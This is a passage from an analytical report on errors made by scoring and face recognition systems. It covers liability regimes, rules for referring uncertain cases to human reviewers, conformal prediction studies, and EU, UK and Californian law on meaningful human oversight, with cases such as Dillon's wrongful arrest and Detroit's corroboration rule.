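Courts have occasionally relaxed the rule. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken a harmful drug during pregnancy could not show which company had made the pills. The California Supreme Court let them recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to each company's market share. A similar rule would compensate each of the 30 people for a third of her loss. The agency would then pay for ten errors, the number it caused, though 20 of the 30 people would receive money for errors that would have happened anyway.

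### When is an expected error a defect?

Under product liability, an injured person has to prove a defect but not carelessness. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly treats software as a product. Member states have to put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

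An error rate that is normal for such a product and disclosed by the provider will often meet this test. A claimant has a better case if the system errs more often in use than the provider promised, or if the provider presented the output misleadingly, for example by labelling a similarity score as a probability.

Statistics about a group can sometimes prove a defect in one item. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that every pacemaker in a series with an abnormally high risk of failure could count as defective, without proof that a particular patient's pacemaker was faulty. A person harmed by a scoring system might make a similar argument from the system's record in other cases. But the argument requires an abnormally high error rate, so it fails when the system errs as often as expected.

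The revised directive makes defects easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. However, the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data. Someone who loses a loan or a job offer because of a wrong score has suffered none of these. The directive is also aimed mainly at manufacturers, so a bank or police force that chose a bad threshold would not usually be liable under it.

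The European Commission had proposed a companion law for claims based on fault, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have covered more kinds of harm. Once a claimant had proved fault, a court could have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's output. That might have helped the 30 people above, although the agency could have tried to rebut the presumption by showing that two-thirds of the errors would have happened anyway. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

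Wilson and colleagues report that citizen groups had also criticised it for protecting commercial secrets more than claimants and for leaving causation very hard to prove. It also excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to describe their systems as having a "human in the loop". And because it required fault, it would not have helped people harmed by a system that everyone had used carefully.

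### Who should pay for the remaining errors?

The law could help in several ways, which differ in how much the person harmed must still prove.

| Remedy | What the person must show | Does she recover if everyone was careful? | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted burden of proof | Harm, and some basis for suspecting fault or a defect | No, if the defendant can prove it | The defendant at fault |
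| Strict liability for errors | Harm, and that the output was wrong | Yes | The provider or deployer |
| Compensation fund | Harm of a kind the fund covers | Yes | Everyone who pays into the fund |

Shifting the burden of proof helps when the evidence is in the company's files. It would help Dillon more than it would help someone harmed by a well-run system, whose operator could win by producing its records.

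Strict liability would make the deployer pay for each wrong output, which would give it a reason to reduce them. Suppose the hypothetical agency saves £1,000 from each of the 90 frauds it catches, for a total of £90,000. If it has to pay £100 to each of the 495 honest claimants it flags, the bill is £49,500 and the system is still worth using. At £200 each, the bill is £99,000, which is more than the system saves, so the agency must improve it or stop using it. Without these payments, the agency could count only the staff time it spends on false positives.

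But strict liability requires payment for only one kind of error. A police force that had to pay for every false match, but not for missed offenders, would have reason to set its threshold too high, and the offenders it missed could harm more people. Strict liability could also lead providers to withdraw systems that do more good than harm.

A compensation fund suits harms that are rare, expected and hard to blame on anyone. The United States has one for people injured by common vaccines, paid for by a small tax on each dose. Claimants don't have to show that the vaccine was defective or that anyone was careless. Like vaccines, a well-run scoring system harms a few people while benefiting many others. A similar fund for scoring systems should charge each deployer according to its error rate, because if all paid the same levy, none would gain by making fewer errors.

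Some countries already compensate people for mistaken detention without requiring proof of fault. With some exceptions, Germany pays people who are acquitted a fixed sum for each day they were held before trial. Florida compensates certain people who were wrongly convicted and imprisoned, but Dillon was never convicted, so he has to sue.

Strict liability and a fund both depend on being able to tell that an error occurred. Dillon could show that he was the wrong man, but a refused loan applicant can rarely show that she would have repaid. A fund for people like her would have to pay either nobody or everyone who was refused, including those who would have defaulted.

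### Accountability in aggregate

Defenders of scores can argue that scores improve accountability because their errors can be counted. A single error is only twice as likely to come from a system that errs 4 per cent of the time as from one that errs 2 per cent, so it is weak evidence of which system is in use. But 40 errors in 1,000 independent cases are about 2,800 times as likely to come from the worse system. A regulator with those records could fine the provider or require a higher threshold without deciding whether anyone was at fault for a particular error. Regulating several hundred officials this way would be much harder, because each applies an unwritten standard.

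This argument is strong when someone records the outcomes. Dillon's lawyers allege in the ACLU of Florida complaint that Pinellas doesn't track whether FACES searches lead to arrests or dismissals, so it can't detect a pattern of false positives. They also quote the Pinellas sheriff, who answered "No, not really" when asked whether his office audited searches for misuse.

Even good records would do little for a person the system has already harmed, because any fine goes to the state and a better threshold helps people assessed later. According to the ACLU, Dillon could not work for about a month after his arrest and fell behind on his rent. It took nearly a year to expunge the arrest from his record, his police photograph stayed on a county website until a television reporter intervened, and he says nobody has apologised.

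An average error rate also does not show how unevenly the errors may fall. Suppose a system checks everyone ten times a year and is wrong in 2 per cent of checks. If the errors are independent, about 18 per cent of people will suffer at least one a year. If they always fall on the same people, 2 per cent will suffer ten each and everyone else none. Face searches may be closer to the second pattern, because someone who looks like a suspect in one search will still look like him in the next. Dillon's lawyers believe that his photographs are still in the databases that police search. A sheriff's deputy in another county, investigating a 2023 altercation at a bar, also identified him as a suspect through a face search.

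## Can a system hand its uncertain cases to people?

When officials review every output of an accurate system, they may add more errors than they remove. A common proposal is to let the system decide the clear cases and send only the doubtful ones to a person. For example, the system would pay a claim with a 2 per cent estimated chance of fraud but send one with a 45 per cent chance to an official.

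### The referral rule

Suppose a system gives each case a calibrated probability p of being positive. If it decides every case in the more likely direction, its chance of being right is the larger of p and 1 − p. Under the simplest referral rule, it decides only when

max(p, 1 − p) > t,

where t is a value that somebody sets in advance. All other cases go to a person. C. K. Chow analysed this kind of rule in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970).

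In an invented example, a system scores 10,000 cases. It gives a probability of 0.02 to 5,000 of them, 0.10 to 2,000, 0.30 to 1,500, 0.60 to 1,000 and 0.95 to 500.

| t | Cases the system decides | Its errors among them | Cases it refers | Errors it would have made on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10,000 | 1,175 (11.8%) | 0 | – |
| 0.65 | 9,000 | 775 (8.6%) | 1,000 | 400 (40%) |
| 0.80 | 7,500 | 325 (4.3%) | 2,500 | 850 (34%) |
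| 0.92 | 5,500 | 125 (2.3%) | 4,500 | 1,050 (23%) |

A higher t reduces the error rate among the cases the system decides, but it also gives people more work. At 0.80, referral reduces the total number of errors only if people misjudge fewer than 34 per cent of the 2,500 referred cases. Raising t to 0.92 adds 2,000 referrals. The system would have misjudged only 10 per cent of these, so the change reduces total errors only if people misjudge a smaller share of them than that.

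The rule treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If a false positive does one unit of harm and a miss does four, an official should act on any case scored above 0.2, so the hardest cases to decide are those near 0.2, not those near 0.5. At 0.2, the expected harm is 0.8 units whether or not the official acts. At 0.5, acting causes an expected harm of only 0.5 units. But with t at 0.75, the system would decide the case at 0.2 itself and refer the case at 0.5 to a person.

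### Learning to defer

People will not necessarily judge a system's uncertain cases better than the system does. Suppose a system is right about 90 per cent of claims from employees and 70 per cent of claims from self-employed people. Officials can telephone employers but are poor at reading business accounts, so they are right about 99 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second. With 100 claims from each group, the system alone gets 160 right. Referring the self-employed claims to officials because they are less certain lowers the total to 150, whereas referring the employees' claims instead raises it to 169.

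Learning to defer is a family of methods that also model where people are better. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel (2018) proposed one in *Predict Responsibly*. In a common version, the system refers a case when

h(x) > max(p, 1 − p),

where h(x) is its estimate of the chance that a person would correctly decide a case with features x. The fixed value t has become a number that varies from case to case.

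To estimate h(x), developers need past cases for which they have both a person's decision and the right answer. Few agencies have many such cases, and a lender has none for the applicants it refused. The estimate is also based on the staff who made the past decisions, so it may not hold for their successors, or for the same staff when they handle only referred cases.

### Sets of possible answers

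Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of one answer with a probability score. The set is larger when the model is less certain. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Suppose a clinic uses a model to sort marks on the skin into four diagnoses and wants sets that contain the right diagnosis 90 per cent of the time.

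The clinic first collects calibration cases, say 99 marks with known diagnoses that the model did not learn from. For each one, it calculates a nonconformity score, which measures how badly a diagnosis fits the case according to the model. A common score is 1 minus the probability the model gave the diagnosis. If the model gave the true diagnosis a probability of 0.8, the score is 0.2.

The clinic then sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as its cut-off. In general, the cut-off is the score in position

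(n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up,

where n is the number of calibration cases and α is the accepted error rate. With 99 cases and an error rate of 10 per cent, this gives 100 × 0.9 = 90.

When a new patient arrives, the clinic calculates a score for each of the four diagnoses and keeps every diagnosis that scores no higher than the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.75, a patient might get this result:

| Diagnosis | Model's probability | Nonconformity score | In the set? |
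|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless mole | 0.55 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Melanoma | 0.30 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Keratosis | 0.10 | 0.90 | No |
| Wart | 0.05 | 0.95 | No |

The doctor sees "mole or melanoma". If the model had given "mole" a probability of 0.97, the set would have contained only that.

The method works because the patient's true diagnosis also has a score, although nobody knows yet which one it is. If she comes from the same population as the 99 earlier patients, that score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and 90 of those places are at or below the cut-off. This holds even if the model's probabilities are uncalibrated or poor, though a poor model produces larger sets.

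### What the 90 per cent covers

The 90 per cent is an average over patients. Suppose 900 out of 1,000 patients have clear marks, and 95 per cent of their sets, or 855, contain the right diagnosis. Only 45 of the other 100 patients' sets then need to contain it for the total to reach 900. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025), an introduction to the method, explains a set of two diseases as meaning that the disease is "either B or D with 95% probability", which most readers would take as a statement about an individual patient rather than an average over patients.

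No method can guarantee 90 per cent for every individual without assumptions about how the data arise, as Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) note in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*. A clinic can get the guarantee for a specific group, such as patients over 70, by calibrating on that group separately, if it has enough cases. A patient over 70 with an unusual skin type may still fare worse than the group average.

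The guarantee also averages over all the calibration cases the clinic might have collected. With 99 cases, the share of sets that contain the right diagnosis will usually be between 83 and 95 per cent. With 9,999 cases, it will almost certainly be within one or two points of 90. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that inexperienced clinicians may be tempted to use too few cases, because the guarantee formally holds for any number.

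Promises about rare, severe errors require still more data. If a system makes no errors in 59 severe cases, one can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate in such cases is below 5 per cent. Showing a rate below 1 per cent with the same confidence takes 299 cases without an error. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) describes a method for limiting severe errors in medical imaging, which could certify a 5 per cent limit in two of three settings but could not certify a 1 per cent limit in any. After a correction for testing many claims at once, there were too few cases to support the 1 per cent limit, even if there had been no errors.

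The guarantee no longer applies if new cases differ from the calibration cases. Amsterdam could not have used its training data for calibration, because cases labelled as worth investigating were far more common in that data than among real applications.

For a yes-or-no decision, conformal prediction is equivalent to the referral rule. With the score used above and a cut-off of at least 0.5, a set contains both answers exactly when the larger of p and 1 − p is no higher than the cut-off. An agency might therefore decide cases with one answer in the set and refer those with two. But *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) points out that the guarantee does not cover the one-answer sets on their own. If 500 of 1,000 cases have both answers in their sets, those sets always contain the right answer, so all 100 errors permitted by a 90 per cent guarantee can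 fall among the other 500. The system could then be wrong in 20 per cent of the cases it decides and still meet the guarantee. An agency that wants to limit errors among decided cases should measure and control that rate directly, which it can do with methods for selective classification (deciding only some cases).

### How people work with sets

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues tested conformal sets in a trial with 450 people, after registering their analysis plan in advance. Participants identified the object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, the emotion in an online comment, or the type of thing a name in a sentence referred to. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal set. The three-answer lists and the conformal sets contained the right answer about equally often.

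Among the people tested, those with conformal sets were the most accurate on all three tasks. They outperformed people with fixed lists by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect, but were not consistently faster. On the emotion task, people with sets were right 59.1 per cent of the time, people with fixed lists 55.4 per cent, and the model's first choice 67.2 per cent. The model's first choice was also more accurate than people with sets on the task with names, so using the model alone was the most accurate option on two of the three tasks.

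The sets helped most when they contained a single answer, which is when a referral system would have decided the case without a person. When the researchers gave another 50 people larger sets for the emotion task, averaging 2.77 answers instead of 2.49, accuracy fell to 56.9 per cent.

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) used a harder task in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. In their study, 600 people each labelled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 labels. The researchers distorted many of the pictures, for example with blur or artificial frost, so that they no longer resembled the calibration data. On easy pictures, the prediction sets helped people no more than the model's top answer or top ten answers did, and sometimes less. The table gives people's estimated accuracy on the hard, distorted pictures.

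| What people saw | Pictures with smaller sets (30 labels on average) | Pictures with larger sets (91 labels on average) |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 23.6% | 52.2% |
| Top answer with its probability | 16.9% | 40.9% |
| Top ten answers with their probabilities | 36.3% | 30.1% |
| Conformal set | 45.1% | 51.1% |

The smaller sets nearly doubled people's accuracy. The larger ones made no clear difference, probably because few people find a list of 91 possible labels for a picture useful.

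These participants could choose an answer outside the set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested whether people should have that option. In the study, 2,751 people made 194,407 judgements about images in 16 categories. Some had to choose from the set, while others could also pick "Other" and give a different answer. Those who had to choose from the set did better across the whole range of useful set sizes. Without help, people were right 76.0 per cent of the time, and the model alone was right 84.8 per cent.

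This is probably because people who chose an answer outside the set were usually wrong to do so. But a person who must choose from the set will always be wrong when it lacks the right answer. That may be acceptable for labelling pictures, but it is harder to defend when an official has a payslip that proves every answer in the set wrong.

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) later applied the same principle to a series of decisions. In its experiment, 1,600 people played a game in which they fought a wildfire one tile at a time. An AI scored the possible moves, and players could choose only from those that scored close to the best one. A single setting controlled how close a move had to be, and could leave the player anywhere from one move to all of them. Players with this help did about 30 per cent better than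 players without it, and over 2 per cent better than the AI alone. People therefore added something even though the AI alone was far better than unaided players. However, the sets of moves had no conformal guarantee, and a game has a score that lets designers find the best setting by trial. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) extended the use of sets to groups of experts. It reported better classification when a system chose which experts to rely on for each image, but this was a simulation on recorded answers.

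A set also leaves out information that a decision may require. The doctor who sees "mole or melanoma" can't tell whether the probability of melanoma is 0.30 or 0.70, which she would weigh against the harm of missing a cancer when deciding on a biopsy. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) therefore calls the best use of a conformal set "underdefined", whereas decision theory prescribes what to do with calibrated probabilities.

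### Confident errors and hard cases

A system refers only its uncertain cases to people, so they don't see its high-confidence errors. In the invented example with 10,000 cases, 325 people would suffer such an error at a t of 0.80. There may be many more if the probabilities are badly calibrated. An agency can check a random sample of the cases the system decided to estimate how many errors they contain, but checking one case in 50 would find only about six of the 325. The agency could also refer cases on which equally accurate models give different results, which may catch some of one model's high-confidence errors.

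Xu and colleagues found that this problem can remove nearly all the benefit of referral. They tried several rules for dividing questions between GPT-5-mini and people, some based on the model's confidence alone and others on comparing it with the confidence people reported. A perfect rule would have raised accuracy from 68.9 to 77.8 per cent, but combining the two sets of answers in practice achieved only 69.3 per cent, or about four more right answers in 952. The model was about as confident when wrong as when right, so its confidence was a poor guide to which questions people should answer.

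The referred cases are often hard for people too. In the trial by Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, unaided people were less accurate on cases where the model produced larger sets. Xu and colleagues found that unaided people correctly answered 28.4 per cent of the questions their model was least confident about, compared with 43.5 per cent of all questions. The model did better than unaided people on those low-confidence questions, so handing the questions to them would have made the results worse.

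Referral is more likely to work when the person can get information the system lacks, as the child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County can. If a claim has a 45 per cent chance of being fraudulent because the system has no data on the claimant's hours, one call to her employer may settle the matter.

### Who gets referred

Even when referral improves decisions on average, it can burden some groups more than others. Suppose a lender has two groups of 1,000 applicants, and 800 in each would repay. The lender has detailed records for group A and thinner ones for group B. Its scores estimate each applicant's chance of repayment and are calibrated in both groups. It refers every applicant with a score from 0.1 to 0.9 to a human reviewer.

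| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 0.95 and accepted | 800 | 400 |
| Referred | 200, with a score of 0.20 | 600, with a score of 0.70 |
| Good borrowers who are referred | 40 of 800 (5%) | 420 of 800 (53%) |

If a review takes three weeks, more than half the good borrowers in group B have to wait that long, although they are as likely to repay as those in group A. Referral leaves them worse off than if the lender accepted everyone with a score above 0.5, but better off than if it refused everyone below 0.9.

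*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem under British law. It argues that models tend to be less certain about groups that are rare in the training data or have patchy credit records. It cites earlier research which found that letting a model skip its uncertain cases can widen gaps in accuracy between groups, and can lower accuracy for the group where it was already lowest.

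Sargeant and colleagues mainly criticise selective abstention, in which, unlike full referral, a person decides every case. She sees the model's prediction unless its confidence falls below a threshold. They think this could amount to indirect discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, because the threshold, though neutral on its face, may expose a protected group to more delay and to inconsistent decisions by individual officers. The lender could defend the practice as a proportionate way to improve accuracy, unless a less discriminatory method would achieve the same aim.

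They propose selective friction as such a method. The officer always sees the prediction and, when confidence is low, also sees the confidence figure as a warning to slow down. They accept that this could be unlawful too, since the same groups would receive more warnings and officers might count a warning against the applicant. They also recognise that officers may simply approve any prediction that comes without a warning.

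Sargeant and colleagues ran no experiment, so their case for friction rests on argument and earlier studies. One of these studies, *To Trust or to Think* by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021), found that people relied less on wrong advice when the design made them think first, for example by having them wait for the advice or give their own answer before seeing it. Participants liked these designs least. Showing a confidence figure is a much weaker intervention, because a person can ignore it.

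Zhang's results give some support to abstention. On the hard, distorted pictures, people who saw the model's top answer with its probability did worse than people who saw nothing from the model. But these probabilities were badly calibrated, and Sargeant and colleagues assume calibrated ones. Neither result shows whether friction or abstention would be fairer to applicants for credit.

Conformal sets can also help people more with some groups than with others. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues gave 600 people tasks such as guessing someone's occupation from a photograph. Ordinary conformal sets raised the odds of a right answer by 34 per cent when the photograph showed a younger person, but by only 8 per cent when it showed an older one. The researchers then calibrated the sets separately for each age group, so that they contained the right answer about equally often for every group. This is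 a widely accepted standard of fairness for such sets, but meeting it made the benefits less equal. The odds rose by 37 per cent for younger people and fell by 9 per cent for older ones, though the fall could be due to chance.

The model was less accurate on the photographs of older people, so it could reach the same 90 per cent only by offering more possible answers, and long sets help people less. The gap between the groups that benefited most and least also grew on the other two tasks, which used written biographies and voice recordings. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend sets of similar size for all groups, although the sets for the group on which the model is less accurate will then omit the right answer more often.

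### When referral reduces errors

Referral improves accuracy when people misjudge fewer of the referred cases than the system would have. In the example with 10,000 cases and a t of 0.80, the system would misjudge 34 per cent of the 2,500 cases it refers. If officials who see the same file misjudge 30 per cent, referral prevents 100 errors, or one for every 25 reviews. If they can ask for documents and misjudge only 10 per cent, it prevents 600 errors, or about one for every four reviews. Referral could therefore be wasteful or well worth doing in the same agency, depending on whether its officials have the time and the power to find out more.

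Before it starts, the agency can test whether officials decide doubtful cases more accurately than the system. It can have officials decide a sample of these cases without seeing the score, then compare their error rate with the system's, separately for each group that the rule refers more often. This is feasible when the correct decision can later be established, for example by checking a claim against payslips. A lender that refuses most doubtful applicants would have to lend to some of them at random to learn whether its officers' judgments are more accurate than the score.

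## Which rules make human oversight more than a formality?

Laws that require human oversight seldom make an agency test whether its officials decide cases better than its system, although it can run such a test. The laws mostly list what the human overseer must know and have the power to do. Narrower rules, such as one that forbids an arrest without independent evidence, are easier for outsiders to check.

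### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The table applies the article's list to an official who opens the invented agency's flagged claims.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What this means for the official |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice malfunctions | She knows that most flags are wrong, and notices if their number suddenly doubles |
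| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that a flag may tempt her to stop looking for signs of honesty |
| Interpret the output correctly | She reads a flag as a 15 per cent chance of fraud |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She can close a flagged file without an investigation |
| Stop the system safely | She can halt the flagging while someone looks into a fault |

The official only has to be able to do these things, not actually do them, so she could meet every requirement and still send every flagged claim for investigation. Being aware of automation bias may not protect her from it either, since the clinicians in Wang's knee-scan experiment denied that the AI had misled them.

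The Act adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, such as live face recognition. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person would confirm a third of false matches, and they judge independently, both will confirm only about a ninth. But if both tend to mistake the same lookalikes for a match, the second check catches few extra errors. EU or national lawmakers can also exempt police, border and asylum authorities where they consider the rule disproportionate, so it may not apply to the arrests in which a false match does the most harm.

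Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to pose a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Police who run face searches on recorded footage may not rely on the result alone to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone.

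A deployer can do this only if it knows enough about the system. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with staff at an Italian bank to examine recruitment software built on another company's language model. The software's provider is responsible for complying with the Act but may be unable to get the technical information it needs from the model's maker. The employer using the software then knows even less about what it is supposed to oversee.

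None of these duties applies yet. Under this year's amendments, they begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. Systems already in use may have longer. The Act as adopted in 2024 covers most of them only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

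### When does a human count as involved?

The AI Act requires human oversight of a high-risk system whether or not a human makes the final decision. British and Californian law instead give the person affected more rights if a human was not sufficiently involved in the decision.

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. The relevant part of the Act has been in force since February 2026. It allows most solely automated decisions, but the organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", although ministers can make regulations about which cases qualify. The ICO's guidance on AI, written under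 the earlier law, says that reviewers must weigh up the recommendation, look at all the available data, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation.

California's privacy regulator has written a more specific definition of human involvement, which businesses must follow from January 2027. A human counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. If a lender or employer makes a significant decision without such a person, it has to notify people beforehand, explain its use of the system on request, and often let them opt out. The rules don't apply to public agencies.

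California's test is easier to apply. A recruiter fails it if she can't say what a score of 4 out of 5 means, however long she spends on each file. The British test is more flexible, but a company may not know whether it has passed until a regulator or court decides. Neither test requires the reviewer to improve the decisions, so someone who studies every file carefully but adds more errors than she removes could pass both.

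Both tests also give companies a reason to exaggerate the reviewer's role, because the person affected has fewer rights if the review counts as human involvement. A refused applicant can't see whether the reviewer spent ten minutes or ten seconds on her file.

### A gate or a switch

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes between a human who is a necessary step in a decision and one who can correct it. An official who must sign every refusal before it takes effect is a necessary step. If refusals go out automatically but she can stop or change them, her role is corrective. An older ten-level scale of automation puts these roles at neighbouring levels. At one, the computer acts if a human approves, and at the other, it acts unless she vetoes the action in time. Baum and Laux argue that the difference between these levels, though small on the scale, changes the human's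 role entirely.

Baum and Laux read the GDPR's restriction on solely automated decisions as requiring a gate, where an official must approve each decision, and Article 14 of the AI Act as requiring a switch, which lets a person intervene or stop the system. An official who signs everything satisfies the wording of the GDPR but oversees nothing. Baum and Laux think a well-prepared person with a switch may protect people better. She can also keep a critical distance more easily because she isn't part of the process she oversees.

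The AI Act doesn't follow this division consistently, because its two-person rule for face matches creates a gate, though for good reason. When a reviewer is overloaded, cases behind a gate wait, while cases she could have stopped with a switch go ahead. Waiting protects a man whom police would otherwise arrest, but it harms a claimant who has no money for rent. The better arrangement therefore depends partly on what happens to people if the reviewer does nothing.

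The timing of the correction also matters. Baum and Laux count weekly checks of a system's logs as corrective control, along with limits that people set in advance and can revise. The police chiefs who chose the threshold for the Police National Database had the second kind of control. They could change the number of false matches in every later search, but they could not look at any individual match.

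### How oversight can protect a flawed system

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. He concluded that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them. He also thinks the policies do harm, because they let an agency point to the official who checks a poor system's output when the agency should have to defend the system.

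Austria's employment service, for example, praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers receive. When people criticised it, the service called it a "second opinion" that a human reviews. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a false face match. The police chief blamed the investigation, not the software, although he had said the software was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the detectives should have done better but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible, because they chose to use the system.

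Green finds a contradiction in the Loomis judgment. The court allowed judges to consider a COMPAS score but upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. A score is useful only if it can change sentences, and it then has to be good enough to do so. Because the court trusted judges' discretion, it could avoid deciding whether COMPAS was good enough.

He makes a similar argument about overrides. If an agency expects its officials to override a system often because the system makes mistakes, it should improve the system or stop using it. If the system ignores something important, the agency should make it account for that or stop using it. This is persuasive when the agency knows in advance what is missing, but less so for facts that come up in a single case, such as what a caller tells the child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County.

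Green proposes requiring agencies to justify a system in writing before using it, with evidence that any human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. He would not accept every system that passed such a test, because a use can be unjust even when the results are accurate and the reviewers are excellent. For example, he thinks the police should not use face recognition at all.

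The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, shares many of these concerns. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists assumptions that are often wrong. One is that people who have the power to override a system will use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort the unemployed into three groups that received different support. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

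Another assumption, that reviewers share the law's aims, may not hold. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. They were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one that was not. They also tended to put their employer's interests above fairness, which better training in how to read a score would not change.

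The EDPS recommends that deployers treat a system as if it made the decisions itself when operators rely heavily on its suggestions. Deployers would then benefit much less from adding a token reviewer. But the EDPS does not say how heavy the reliance must be, and it presents its paper as practical advice, not as an interpretation of the law.

Even willing reviewers can have too little time to check every decision properly. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 test answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Some preferred to focus on borderline grades or on the kinds of mistakes they thought the AI was likely to make.

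### Discretion and a person to appeal to

These criticisms do not imply that agencies should remove the human, and Green himself rejects that conclusion. Officials such as judges and social workers have discretion partly because no rule can anticipate every situation. A system that stops a benefit when someone misses three appointments will also stop it for someone who missed them while in hospital, unless its designers provided for that case. If no official may depart from the result, the claimant also has nobody to explain herself to.

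This argument supports some human roles better than others. An official who hears appeals sees cases in which somebody claims to have found a mistake, and usually receives new information with them. Suppose a system decides 1,000 claims and gets 20 wrong. If half of the people it wronged and 5 per cent of everyone else appeal, there will be 59 appeals, 10 of them against wrong decisions. Errors then make up 17 per cent of the official's cases, rather than 2 per cent. If the agency spends the same hours on the appeals as it would have spent on all 1,000 claims, the official has about 17 times as long for each.

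The other ten people whom the system wronged get no help, and they may be the ones least able to write a letter or wait for an answer. An agency that relies on appeals also needs a way to find mistakes about people who never complain. California's rules don't address this problem. They encourage appeals by letting a business skip the opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision.

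### Evidence other than the match

A corroboration rule specifies what other evidence must support a score before anyone acts on it. It is meant to keep people from treating a lead as proof, and a supervisor can check whether the other evidence is in the file.

Detroit has such a rule because its police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a false face match. According to Eurasia Review, the settlement that a federal court approved in 2024 bars police from putting someone in a line-up based on a face match alone. They also may not apply for an arrest warrant based only on a match and a witness then picking the same person. Detectives must document independent, reliable evidence and have a supervisor review it.

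If the Detroit chief's figure of 96 per cent is right, the odds are 24 to 1 that a face match is wrong. In the earlier invented example, a witness who picked out the suspect multiplied the odds of guilt by six, or by only 1.5 if the suspect was an innocent man who closely resembled the culprit. The probability of guilt would rise from 4 per cent to 20 per cent in the ordinary case, and to about 6 per cent with the lookalike. Neither probability comes close to justifying an arrest. If the police instead found phone records that were a hundred times more likely to exist if the suspect was guilty than if he was innocent, the probability would rise to about 81 per cent without any witness.

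Detroit's rule would have covered the arrests of Jalil Richardson and Robert Dillon, since investigators in both cases relied on a face match and a witness's choice from photographs. The police policy in Dillon's case already treated face matches only as leads. Detroit's rule is more useful because it names a combination of evidence that is not enough for an arrest.

Under Western Australia's policy on live searches, an alert alone gives officers no grounds to arrest someone or use other police powers. They must confirm the match before they intervene. The force made 79 arrests in the first three months of its trial, and Eurasia Review points out that the force's figures do not establish that any were wrongful.

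Rules that prohibit acting on a match "alone" or "solely" are easy to satisfy with weak evidence. A second look at the same two photographs adds a human opinion but hardly any new information. The police cited such a comparison when they defended Alvi Choudhury's arrest. Eurasia Review proposes asking what reliable evidence would connect the person to the offence if the software had never suggested his name.

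The number of wrongful arrests such rules prevent is hard to estimate. Only three wrongful arrests after false face matches had become public in Detroit before the settlement, so a few years without another would prove little. The rule will also sometimes keep police from arresting a guilty person because they have only a match and a witness. Detroit could measure both effects better by recording how often supervisors reject warrant requests and what detectives find when they look for more evidence.

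### Publishing the right error rates

Published error rates help outsiders judge a system without relying on assurances. But a correct rate can still mislead if it has the wrong denominator, as Western Australia's 0.0009 per cent showed. Eurasia Review recommends that police report false alerts as a share of both scans and alerts, along with the interventions that follow and serious errors discovered later.

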